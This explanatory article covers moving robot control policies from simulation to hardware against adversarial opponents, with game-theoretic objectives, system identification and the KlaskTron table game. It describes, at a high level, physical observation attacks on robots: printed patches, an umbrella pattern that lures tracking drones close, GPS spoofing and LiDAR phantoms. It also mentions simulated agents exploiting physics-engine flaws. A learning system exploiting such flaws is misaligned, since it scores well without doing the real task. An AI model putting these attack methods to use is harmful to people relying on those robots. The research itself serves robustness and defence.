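# Transferring policies from simulation to the real world when opponents are adversarial

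## Why policies trained in simulation fail against real opponents

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. It has produced walking robots, agile drones and dexterous mechanical hands. Most of that work deals with terrain, wind or awkward objects, which do not respond to the robot's weaknesses. Transfer is harder when there is an opponent, such as a table tennis player, a rival racing drone or an intruder dodging a patrol. The controller then has to handle both a machine and surroundings that do not move quite as the simulator computed, and an opponent that does not behave like the ones it trained against.

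### Learning to act in a simulator

Researchers call such a controller a *policy*. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a typical one. Fifty times a second, it takes in the last eight readings of the ball's position and velocity and of the robot's joints, and outputs a velocity for each of eight joints.

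*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. The designer specifies a reward, a number the agent earns at each step (one point for returning the ball, say), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total rises. The usual mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a model of one agent acting in states that change with its actions and yield rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Training maximizes the expected return of the policy π,

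$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained their base policies for roughly 2.4 billion simulated steps, which would take a physical robot about a year and a half of continuous play at 50 actions a second. Simulators can run much faster. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot version of KLASK, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic strikers from beneath the board. Its simulator runs 20 million steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, while the physical game, at 50 steps a second, would take more than four and a half days. In the Stanford lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Guanya Shi adds that simulated crashes don't hurt anyone or wear out gears,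 and that a simulator provides exact values for quantities that are hard to measure on a physical robot. Human partners are the scarcest resource, and an earlier table tennis system needed six hours of physical fine-tuning to learn to rally with just one.

### What an opponent changes

A *Markov game* is an MDP with several agents, whose joint actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. With two players, the transition rule becomes P(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the robot's action and b is the opponent's. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number, V(π, ν), describes the outcome for both. It is the robot's expected return when the robot follows policy π and the opponent follows policy ν. A point in table tennis fits this definition, but drone racing fits it less well because both drones lose if they collide. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent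 Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) therefore treats racing as a general-sum game, in which the players' rewards need not cancel.

Three ideas from game theory recur throughout the subject. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given fixed policy. For the opponent of a robot playing π it is

$$\nu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\pi)\in\arg\min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu).$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game the pair (π\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium if, for every π and ν,

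$$V(\pi,\nu^{*})\;\le\;V(\pi^{*},\nu^{*})\;\le\;V(\pi^{*},\nu).$$

The middle term is the value of the game, v\*. *Exploitability* is the value of the game minus what a policy secures against a best response:

$$e(\pi)=v^{*}-\min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu).$$

In a simple model of a penalty kick, the goalkeeper dives left or right and saves the shot exactly when it guesses the side. At equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, and the keeper saves 50 percent of shots. A keeper that dives left 70 percent of the time still saves 50 percent against a striker who mixes evenly, so a test against that striker would never reveal the bias. A striker who always shoots right lowers the save rate to 30 percent, down from 50, so the keeper's exploitability is 0.2.

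### Model mismatch and opponent mismatch

Some systems fold the opponent into the surroundings. D'Ambrosio and colleagues model table tennis as an MDP with the human as part of the environment. The transitions that such a policy experiences are then

$$P_{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\nu(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

and training can get either factor wrong. An error in P is *model mismatch*, a difference between the simulated and the real dynamics, sensors or delays. An error in ν is *opponent mismatch*, a difference between the opponents met in training and those met in deployment.

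Model mismatch has many sources, known collectively in the literature as the "reality gap". *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) traces them to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. In most simulators, for example, a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag and have dead zones and slack in the gears. Guanya Shi separates parametric mismatch, where the simulator includes an effect but gives it the wrong value, from non-parametric mismatch, where it leaves the effect out. Better measurement can correct a friction coefficient, but it can't make up for a simulator that has no term for turbulent air.

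Ramachandran and colleagues measured the time and distance their striker needs to reverse direction in a fast game. Stopping from its peak speed of 0.5 meters per second takes 77 milliseconds and 2 centimeters, and reaching the same speed in the opposite direction takes another 111 milliseconds and 7 centimeters. A reversal therefore takes about nine control steps. Policies trained with idealized motors failed as soon as the team ran them on the hardware.

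Using several robots creates a mismatch between simulation and reality that doesn't arise with one robot. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), some robots finish a commanded action within a time step and others do not, and the slow ones finish that action before starting the next. The same joint action from the same starting state can therefore lead to different next states, even if the simulator models each robot well on its own.

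Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions. In table tennis, this kind of simplification can cause problems even when the opponent isn't trying to deceive. An earlier system sampled each component of an incoming ball's position and velocity independently, within bounds taken from real shots. In real shots these components are correlated (a ball driven fast across the table seldom also climbs steeply), so the simulator produced balls that amateurs rarely play. D'Ambrosio and colleagues sampled whole recorded shots instead, and saw faster training and higher return rates.

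A robot goalkeeper with invented numbers illustrates both model mismatch and opponent mismatch. The keeper slides at 2 meters per second, the ball takes half a second to arrive, and shots are spread evenly up to 1 meter to either side. In the simulator, the motors respond instantly, so the keeper reaches every shot. On the real robot, the motors respond a tenth of a second late, and this model mismatch shrinks the keeper's reach to 0.8 meters, so it saves 80 percent of shots. Opponent mismatch occurs even with perfect motors if a human striker feints, which the training strikers never did. The keeper then slides the wrong way for 0.15 seconds before turning, gets only 0.4 meters to the correct side, and saves 40 percent. With both the lag and the feint, its reach is 0.2 meters and it saves 20 percent.

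### How the two compound

So far the goalkeeper loses 20 points to the lag, 60 to the feint, and 80 to both, so the losses add up. The interaction appears once the striker notices the lag, stops feinting, and places every shot in the outermost 20 centimeters. The table gives the save rate for this case.

| | Shots spread evenly | Every shot in the outer 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Motors as simulated | 100% | 100% |
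| Motors a tenth of a second late | 80% | 0% |

Good aim by the shooter doesn't reduce the goalkeeper's saves on its own, and lag alone reduces them by a fifth, but the two together eliminate them. Without an opponent, situations that the simulator models poorly come up about as often as chance dictates, whereas an opponent can create them on every play.

The same point is visible in the formula by which Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in dynamics,

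$$G_{\mathrm{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(P_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where D is any measure of the difference between two distributions. The average runs over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. An opponent influences which ones occur, so the same simulator can be accurate enough against one opponent and badly wrong against another. A single accuracy figure for a simulator, measured on trajectories its builders chose, leaves this out.

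Skilled opponents of the table tennis robot discovered over a few games that it struggled with underspin and with balls that stayed low, and they exploited both. This is good evidence that human opponents look for weaknesses. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute the robot's difficulties to poor detection of spin and a built-in limit that kept the paddle away from the table, so the games are only weak evidence about errors in the simulated physics.

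A policy can also fail against an opponent that nobody designed to exploit it. Pasumarti and colleagues raced several policies against one another on real quadrotors, including one that had transferred badly from simulation and flew erratically. Against this rival, the policy trained by competition failed to finish any of its three races. It crashed twice while holding a clear lead and once as both drones rushed for the same gate. In simulation, it had won 66 percent of its races against the same rival on the same track. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failures to the rival's behavior, which was unlike anything their policy had met in training. The gap between simulation and reality had changed how the rival flew, and so had changed the opponent their policy faced. Three races are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the effect occurs on hardware.

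Training can also lead a policy to exploit the simulator's errors when no opponent is present. An optimizer keeps whichever behavior scores best in simulation, and that behavior may score well only because the simulator overrates it. Suppose ten ways of diving each save 50 percent of real shots, and the simulator misjudges each by ten percentage points, up or down with equal chance. The best-scoring dive will almost always show a 60 percent save rate in simulation. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, call this effect simulation optimization bias. The bias is always optimistic, and on average it shrinks as training uses more simulators that differ from one another. That result assumes the target world comes from the same distribution as the training simulators, which may not be true for a real robot.

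Competitive training does not remove the problem, because both sides learn under the same faulty physics. Muratore and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, whose agents learned to exploit the physics engine for an unexpected advantage in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Neither the robot nor its opponent can use such tricks in the real world.

In the last form of interaction, differences between the simulator and the hardware change the equilibrium itself. In the penalty kick example, the real robot's motor for rightward dives might be weak, so that a correct guess to the right saves only half the shots. The policy from simulation still dives each way half the time, which gives it zero exploitability in the simulator. The same policy is exploitable on the hardware, where a striker who always shoots right holds its save rate to 25 percent. A keeper that dived right two times in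 three would save 33 percent of shots against any striker.

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, give a more dramatic example. As an illustration, they constructed a general-sum game between a fisherman and a law enforcement agency. The state counts the fisherman's punishments, and he loses his license at 100. One parameter of the environment is 0.049 in one city and 0.051 in another. The equilibrium learned in the first city ends with a revoked license, and the one learned in the second ends with no punishment. In a zero-sum game given by a table of payoffs, the value cannot jump like this, because it changes by no more than the largest change in any payoff, though the equilibrium strategies can still change abruptly.

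### A short history

Control engineers worked on the physics part of this problem for decades before neural networks were applied to it. They designed controllers on simplified models, such as an inverted pendulum in place of a walking machine, and then ran them on the real system. Robust control accounted for the modeling error explicitly. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) describes this approach as a zero-sum game between the designer and "nature", an imaginary adversary that picks the worst dynamics the model allows. Research on games between real decision-makers started separately. Lloyd Shapley defined what are now called Markov games in 1953, and Michael Littman brought them into reinforcement learning in 1994.

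Roboticists recognized early that learning makes the mismatch worse. Muratore and colleagues credit Rodney Brooks with warning in 1992 about controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators during learning, and achieved what Muratore and colleagues call arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. *Domain randomization* extended the idea from noise to physics by training across many simulators whose parameters are drawn at random from chosen ranges. It resembles robust control, and Guanya Shi equates the two, but standard domain randomization maximizes the average return over the random draws, while robust control guards against the worst case.

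Starting in 2017, researchers replaced some of the random draws with a learned adversary that pushes and disturbs the robot during training. In 2019, others trained an adversary to defeat one particular finished policy that no longer changed.

Tests on hardware against live opponents came later. In 2024, the table tennis robot of D'Ambrosio and colleagues won 13 of 29 matches against people, but none against advanced players. The drone races followed in 2025 and KlaskTron in 2026. In April 2026, Sony AI (2026) announced that *Nature* had published a paper on Ace, a table tennis robot. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, the robot improved by playing against itself in simulation. In the published matches, held in April 2025, Ace beat elite players and lost to professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals under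 official competition rules between February and April 2026. These later results come from the company's own account.

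## Specifying the adversary and choosing the objective

Before training, a designer has to decide what the policy must withstand and how to score it across the conditions it may meet. The training algorithm optimizes only what the designer specified. If the simulated adversary can only push the robot, training does not prepare the policy for a real opponent who feints.

### What the adversary controls

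*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by which part of the decision process the attacker changes. Some attacks alter what the policy observes, and the rest alter the dynamics by changing the action, the state or the transition rule. The table adapts this scheme to a robot with an opponent.

| The adversary controls | Where it enters the model | Physical example |
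|---|---|---|
| Forces on the robot's body | The next state | A shove or a gust of wind |
| Physical parameters | The transition rule P | A slippery floor, a worn motor |
| The policy's actions | Between the policy and the motors | A steering angle that comes out a few degrees off |
| The policy's observations | The input to the policy | A printed pattern that misleads a camera |
| Another body in the same world | The opponent's action b in P(s′ \| s, a, b) | A rival drone cutting across a gate |

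Researchers often model the adversary as forces because forces are easy to add to a simulator and many modeling errors amount to a missing force. "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (2017) trains an adversary that applies forces at set points on the robot's body. But a force is a poor substitute for an opponent. It is harsher than a real opponent in that it can act anywhere without having to travel there, but milder because it can't block a path or feint.

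Adversaries that tamper with actions come in two standard versions, which *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits to Tessler and colleagues. In one, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with a fixed probability. In the other, the motors always execute a blend of the two,

$$a'=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,a_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

Suppose α is 0.1, the policy commands 2 meters per second and the adversary commands the same speed in reverse. The robot then moves at 1.6 meters per second, much as it would with a weak motor. Under the replacement version, it moves forward at full speed on nine steps in ten and backward on the other, as it might with a faulty connection.

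### What the adversary knows

Wind does not respond to the policy, but a human opponent sees the robot's movements and can learn its habits. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. Schott and colleagues call this attacker *white-box*, and use *black-box* for attackers who can only observe the policy's behavior. A black-box attacker can train a substitute network, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original. It can also train an adversarial policy by playing against the original many times.

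An adversary's knowledge and its control over the victim are separate assumptions. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by another controller, and never tests perturbations on its victim before the attack. But it can read and change the victim's observations at every step, which few real opponents could do.

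A white-box adversary can be realistic when a product is on sale, because secrecy is hard to maintain. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlyTrap* that an attacker can buy the same model of drone and reverse-engineer its software.

### Attacks on observations

In an observation attack the robot's picture of the world changes and the world itself does not. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form. The attacker sees the true state s_t and shows the policy a false one, s̃_t, within a budget ε:

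$$\|\tilde s_t-s_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P\big(\cdot\mid s_t,\pi(\tilde s_t)\big).$$

The budget caps the change to each coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel. Without an attacker, an MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues showed that such a policy need not exist once an attacker perturbs the observations optimally.

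*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running memory of the images it has seen. The memory dilutes errors in single frames, so they looked for errors that would accumulate. They collected 600 perturbations that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward, and extracted the 32 image patterns that best summarized them. During play the attack adjusted only the strengths of those patterns, smoothly from frame to frame. It shifted no color value by more than 24 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it cut a simulated walker's return from 952 to 704 and the agent's Pong score from 21 to 3. Substituting 32 random patterns reduced the walker's return by 7 percent, compared with 26 percent for the extracted patterns. The attack was white-box and ran entirely in simulation, and each figure averages only five episodes.

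To carry out that attack on a robot, someone would have to intercept the camera's images before they reach the policy. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) describes hardware that does this on the camera's data bus, but an opponent across a table has no such access. An outsider can still change what the sensors measure. The same paper lists printed patches and deceptive signs for cameras, false GPS signals, phantom points for LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and sound at the resonant frequency of a motion sensor.

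These routes reach some inputs more easily than others. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes this for a mobile robot with a camera and LiDAR. Sensors inside a robot's joints are even harder to reach from outside. A designer who allows the same ε on every input is therefore training against an attacker who probably doesn't exist, and may be setting ε too low for the camera.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested a patch that obeys some of these physical limits. The patch is a 25-centimeter square that lies under an object the robot has to handle and appears in correct perspective in both of the robot's camera views. In simulated tasks, it cut one policy's success rate from 95.5 percent to 32.5. A patch of random colors cut it to 62.25, so about half the drop came from having any unfamiliar square in the scene. A second policy, which they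 did not use to design the patch, provides stronger evidence. Its success rate fell from 99 percent to about 37 with the designed patch and to 92 with the random one.

Xie and colleagues carried out an observation attack on real drones. Camera drones that follow a person typically hold their distance by keeping the person's outline the same size in the image. An umbrella printed with an optimized pattern makes the drone's estimate of that outline shrink, so the drone flies closer until someone can catch it in a net or it crashes. The attack succeeded in every white-box trial on a drone they had built, and they also demonstrated it on three commercial models without access to the software. Because those drones run a vision tracker and a distance controller rather than a policy trained in simulation, the result shows that outsiders can cause false observations but not how such a policy would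 cope with them.

An opponent may not need a prop to cause false observations. The table tennis players who kept hitting underspin at a robot that read spin poorly did so through ordinary play.

### Who commits first

A deployed policy is usually fixed, so the designer commits first and opponents can adapt afterward. How much this hurts performance depends on what the opponents can see. In the penalty kick described earlier, a goalkeeper who dives each way half the time can announce that policy and still save 50 percent of shots. But the keeper saves none if the striker can wait for the dive and then shoot the other way, and saves them all if the keeper can wait for the shot. A randomized policy can still work when opponents know it, but only if they can't react to each action as it happens.

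The same issue arises when the adversary is nature. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) show that the best policy and its value can both depend on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls the two orders of play "agent first" and "nature first". Assuming that nature reacts to each action is often too pessimistic for physics, since a floor doesn't become slippery because the robot decided to turn, but the same assumption can be about right for a quick opponent.

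Suilen and colleagues also ask whether nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones. Suppose a robot has to make one left turn and one right turn, and uneven grip gives the left turn a success rate of x and the right turn 1 − x, with x between 0.1 and 0.9. If x stays the same for the whole run, the worst chance of completing both turns is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. If nature can choose x again for the second turn, it can set x to 0.1 for the left turn and 0.9 for the right, and the chance falls to 1 percent. Many algorithms assume that nature's choices are independent because this makes the worst case much easier to compute. Some of the caution in the resulting policies therefore comes from this assumption rather than from the robot's actual surroundings.

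### Average, worst case and regret

Let ξ stand for one complete condition, meaning the physics together with the opponent's behavior, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π in it. The average-case objective weights the conditions by a probability distribution p:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The *maximin objective* is to choose the policy whose worst-case return is highest. The worst case is taken over an *uncertainty set* U, the collection of models against which the policy has to perform. The term usually covers only dynamics, but U can include opponents as well:

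$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in U}J(\pi,\xi).$$

*Minimax regret* compares the policy with the best one available for each condition, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\xi\in U}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi)\Big].$$

The three objectives can disagree completely. The table gives invented returns for three policies in three conditions, with equal weights for the average.

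| Policy | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | **50** | 10 | 28 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 38 | 41 | **38** | 55 |
| C | 80 | 35 | 25 | 46.7 | 25 | **20** |

The best returns in the three conditions are 100, 40 and 38. Policy A falls short of the best return only in condition 3, by 28, and policy B only in condition 1, by 55. Policy C falls short in all three conditions, by 20, 5 and 13. A designer would choose A to maximize average return, B to maximize worst-case return, and C to minimize maximum regret, the largest shortfall from the best return.

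Ordinary domain randomization maximizes the average, which is simple to optimize because the algorithm only has to sample conditions and train on them. However, someone has to specify the probabilities p. If conditions 1 and 2 are equally likely, A remains the best choice on average until the probability of condition 3 reaches about 45 percent. That margin is comfortable when weather determines the condition, but an opponent who can bring about condition 3 at will raises its probability to 100 percent, and A then returns 10.

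Maximin needs no probabilities, and it guarantees that B returns at least 38 whatever the opponent does, provided that U contains the real situation. Critics usually complain that it is too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) warns that such solutions may do poorly when conditions are milder than the worst case, and B does give up 55 points in condition 1. Defenders usually reply that the designer made the uncertainty set too wide. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, where a policy that has to work in any conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

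Suppose measurements show that condition 3 cannot occur. Removing it from the set raises A's worst case from 10 to 40, level with B's, and A is at least as good as B in both remaining conditions. So the reply works when the set contains impossible conditions, but not when condition 3 is rare, because maximin then gives up 55 points to protect against something that hardly ever happens. Objectives between the two extremes exist for such cases. Muratore and colleagues mention that Rajeswaran and colleagues maximized a low quantile of the return, though only in simulation.

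*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends regret as a less conservative objective that is still robust, and planners of anti-poaching patrols have used it too. One advantage of regret is that it can still distinguish between policies when all of them fail in some condition. If all three policies returned 0 in a fourth condition, their worst cases would tie at 0 and maximin could not rank them. Their regret there would also be 0, so their largest regrets would stay at 28, 55 and 20.

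Choosing by regret has its own weaknesses. It does not guarantee a minimum return, so if any return below 30 means a crash, C crashes in condition 3. The choice also depends on which alternatives are included. Without B, the best return in condition 3 is only 25, A's largest regret drops to 15, and A replaces C as the choice, even though the returns of A and C have not changed.

Regret is also harder to compute, because it requires the best policy for every condition. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) approximates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments and measuring how far the first agent falls behind. If the antagonist is weak, the estimate is too low. Exact methods have proved difficult even for small problems. The 2020 planning paper claimed an exact solution when the uncertainties are independent,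 but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) withdraws such a claim for what appears to be the same method.

Maximin is the natural starting point for a robot facing a capable opponent, as long as measurements set the limits of U. It is harder to justify when the opponent isn't trying to make the robot fail.

### Zero-sum and general-sum settings

Preparing for the worst case is the same as preparing for a sensible opponent in a zero-sum game, but not in driving. The table shows an invented encounter where two cars reach a narrow gap at the same time. Each cell gives the robot car's payoff and then the other driver's.

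| | Other driver waits | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot car waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Robot car goes | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

The maximin policy is to wait every time, which guarantees the robot a payoff of at least 1. It is also part of a Nash equilibrium, since waiting is the robot's best response to a driver who always goes. But once other drivers learn that the robot car always waits, they can take advantage of it by going every time, which raises their payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the robot's from 2 to 1.

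Making the robot car harder to exploit would risk crashes. If it went one time in ten, a driver who always goes would average 1.7 and one who always waits would average 1.9. A driver who understood this would wait, and the robot car would average 2.1. But if a driver failed to notice and kept going, one encounter in ten would end in a crash. Few designers would accept that, so a good driving policy may have to remain exploitable. The formal measure of exploitability doesn't settle the matter either, because it needs a single value of the game, and here one equilibrium gives the robot car 3 and another gives it 1.

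*Beyond Crash* (2026) cites research in which ordinary-looking road conditions force cautious driving software to stop repeatedly. Its own attack uses a second vehicle that drives realistically while diverting the victim onto a different route. Neither attack requires a threat of collision, so a designer who trained only against drivers trying to cause a crash would miss both.

Whether drone racing is general-sum depends on the reward the designer writes. If a drone earns 1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 when both crash, the race is zero-sum, and a drone that is about to lose gains by ramming its rival. Subtracting 5 points from each drone's reward for a crash removes that incentive and makes the race general-sum.

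## Making the simulator match the hardware

Engineers can reduce model mismatch before training. They record how the robot moves, adjust the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way, and then vary any parameters they could not measure well. This leaves an opponent fewer badly modeled situations to exploit, though it does not reduce opponent mismatch.

### Measuring the robot and fitting parameters

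*System identification* means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from recordings of the real robot. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a system for dexterous manipulation, follows the usual procedure. The researchers sent the robot's joints sinusoidal commands at several frequencies and amplitudes, and recorded the motion. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping, written together here as θ, that brought the simulated joint positions q closest to the real ones:

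$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|q^{\text{sim}}_{m,t}(\theta)-q^{\text{real}}_{m,t}\big\|^{2}.$$

Here M is the number of recorded runs and N is the number of steps in each. The search algorithm tries a batch of parameter values, keeps those that fit best, and draws the next batch near them. This is a black-box search because it uses only the simulator's outputs. Some researchers instead write the simulator so that they can compute the gradient of the error and use it to adjust the parameters. According to *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), recent work favors black-box search.

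A policy that fails on the hardware can still supply recordings for fitting the simulator. In *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic Tackling IROS'24 Competition "AI Olympics with RealAIGym"* (2024), competitors trained a policy to swing up and balance a two-link pendulum with one motor, but it worked in simulation and failed on the real machine. They recorded simulation-trained policies running on the hardware, replayed the measured torques in the simulator, and fitted the simulator's parameters to those runs.

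Recordings of this kind cover the states that the policy visits. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a procedure based on this idea. The researchers train a policy, run it on a legged robot, adjust the simulator until the policy behaves in simulation as it did on the robot, and retrain. They aim for accuracy only around the states and actions of the learned policy. For a competitive game, the recordings would have to include play against varied opponents.

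A simulator can fit the recordings well and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a 2-kilogram cart has a motor that pushes with 10 newtons, and a 4-kilogram cart has one that pushes with 20. Both accelerate at 5 meters per second squared, so recordings of their motion look the same. But they respond differently when a rival bumps into them, because the same knock changes the heavier cart's speed half as much. Testing each cart with an extra 1-kilogram load would expose the difference before a collision, since the lighter cart would then accelerate at 3.3 meters per second squared and the heavier one at 4.

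Several methods therefore choose the robot's movements for what they reveal:

- *ASID* (2024) first trains an exploration policy in a rough simulator and runs it on the real robot. The researchers then refine the simulator with the resulting data and train the task policy in it. They observe that movements which are informative in simulation are often informative in reality too, even when a task policy would not transfer.
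- *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) keeps a walking policy in control and optimizes the commands it receives. On a real quadruped and a real humanoid, the researchers report improvements of 42 to 63 percent over their baselines.
- *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* designs trajectories that separate the effects of different parameters. It improved policy transfer on three simulated robots, and it made a simulator reproduce the motion of a real humanoid more closely.

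Other researchers have changed how the simulator's parameters are fitted. *Dynamics as Prompts* (2024) trains a transformer, a neural network that reads sequences, to predict the right parameters from the simulated and real trajectories of earlier attempts. *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021) adjusts the parameters using a small amount of real-world video, without sensors attached to the scene. That would help in modeling a rival's robot, since its owner is unlikely to let anyone put sensors on it.

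### Learning what the equations leave out

An *actuator network* is a neural network, trained on recordings of the real motors, that replaces the simulator's motor equations. It reproduces effects, such as motor delay, that fitted parameters cannot.

Hwangbo and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), for the four-legged robot ANYmal. They kept a conventional simulator for the body and trained a network to predict the torque each of the 12 joints would produce. The combined simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and policies for walking and for getting up after a fall transferred zero-shot to the robot.

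Their network learned from measured torques, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) points out that this restricts the method to robots with torque sensors. The network could instead predict a quantity that the robot can already measure, such as velocity. Another option is to train the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for torques that make the simulated motion match the real one, as researchers have done for friction in a robot arm.

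An actuator network is reliable only under conditions like those in its training data. If the robot moved freely while engineers collected that data, the network has no examples of an opponent pushing against the robot.

### Randomizing what remains uncertain

Measurements contain errors and conditions change, so engineers often add domain randomization after fitting the simulator. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few parameters known to matter, because the computation needed to average over simulators grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Most researchers draw new parameter values once per episode. Changing them at every step can break the simulation. For example, if the cubes in a stack suddenly changed size, they would overlap or lose contact.

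Muratore and colleagues advise matching the amount of noise to the precision of the robot's state estimates, because too little has no effect and too much prevents learning. Sampled values must also be physically possible. Sampling the logarithm of a mass, for example, keeps the mass positive.

The data used to fit a simulator's parameters can also help set the range over which to vary each one, since they indicate how uncertain each estimate is. *AdaDexTrack* varied the robot's own parameters slightly around their fitted values, and varied the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects it handled much more widely.

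An invented example shows how wide ranges reduce accuracy. A robot has to slide 1 meter on a single command, and its motors deliver either 80 or 120 percent of the commanded distance, with equal probability. The command that minimizes the average squared miss is 0.96 meters, which leaves the robot 23 centimeters short or 15 centimeters too far. If measurements narrow the range to between 98 and 102 percent, the miss falls to about 2 centimeters.

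A policy that receives a history of observations can avoid much of this compromise. After one slide that falls 20 percent short, it can infer that the motors are weak and command 1.25 meters next time. It learns to do this because the simulators it trained in differed from one another. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policy, which received its previous action and a sparse sample of past joint states. The table tennis robot of D'Ambrosio and colleagues also receives a short history of observations.

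An opponent makes this inference harder. A robot that moves less than commanded may have weak motors, or an opponent may be leaning on it. A policy trained without that kind of contact will probably respond as if the motors were weak, and overshoot when the opponent lets go.

### KlaskTron

Ramachandran and colleagues at ETH Zürich presented KlaskTron at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. Its parts cost less than $2,500. Motors drive a carriage beneath each magnetic striker. A policy observes the positions and velocities of the ball and both strikers, and commands its striker's velocity.

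The team's early policies, trained with idealized motors, failed despite domain randomization. The team then recorded the real motors following circles, diagonals and sweeps at commanded speeds of up to 0.7 meters per second, and used the recordings to train an actuator network with three layers of 64 units. The network takes the commands and velocities from the last ten time steps, or a fifth of a second, and predicts the next velocity. This history lets the network reproduce the motors' delay without an explicit delay term.

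The team chose this design from nine combinations of history length and layer width, each trained with eight random seeds. On recordings held out from training, its root-mean-square error was 0.013 meters per second, with peaks of 0.032 and 0.049 along the two axes on fast trajectories. Policies trained in the simulator with this network and without domain randomization transferred zero-shot.

This took little data, but Ramachandran and colleagues report the amount inconsistently. They give 37,500 samples (12.5 minutes) in the main text and 69,669 samples (23.2 minutes) in the appendix.

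The paper also reports that the real motors follow their commands with an error of 0.013 meters per second, but this number is harder to interpret. If both figures came from the same fast trajectories, a simulator with perfect motors would have been as accurate as the network. The figures probably come from different tests, but the paper does not make this clear.

Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that for KlaskTron precise identification matters more than broad randomization, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They list randomization ranges for friction, the bounciness of collisions and the mass of the ball, but none for the motors. If the failed policies used those ranges, the experiment shows that varying the ball and the board can't make up for a motor delay missing from the simulator, but randomizing the delay might have worked.

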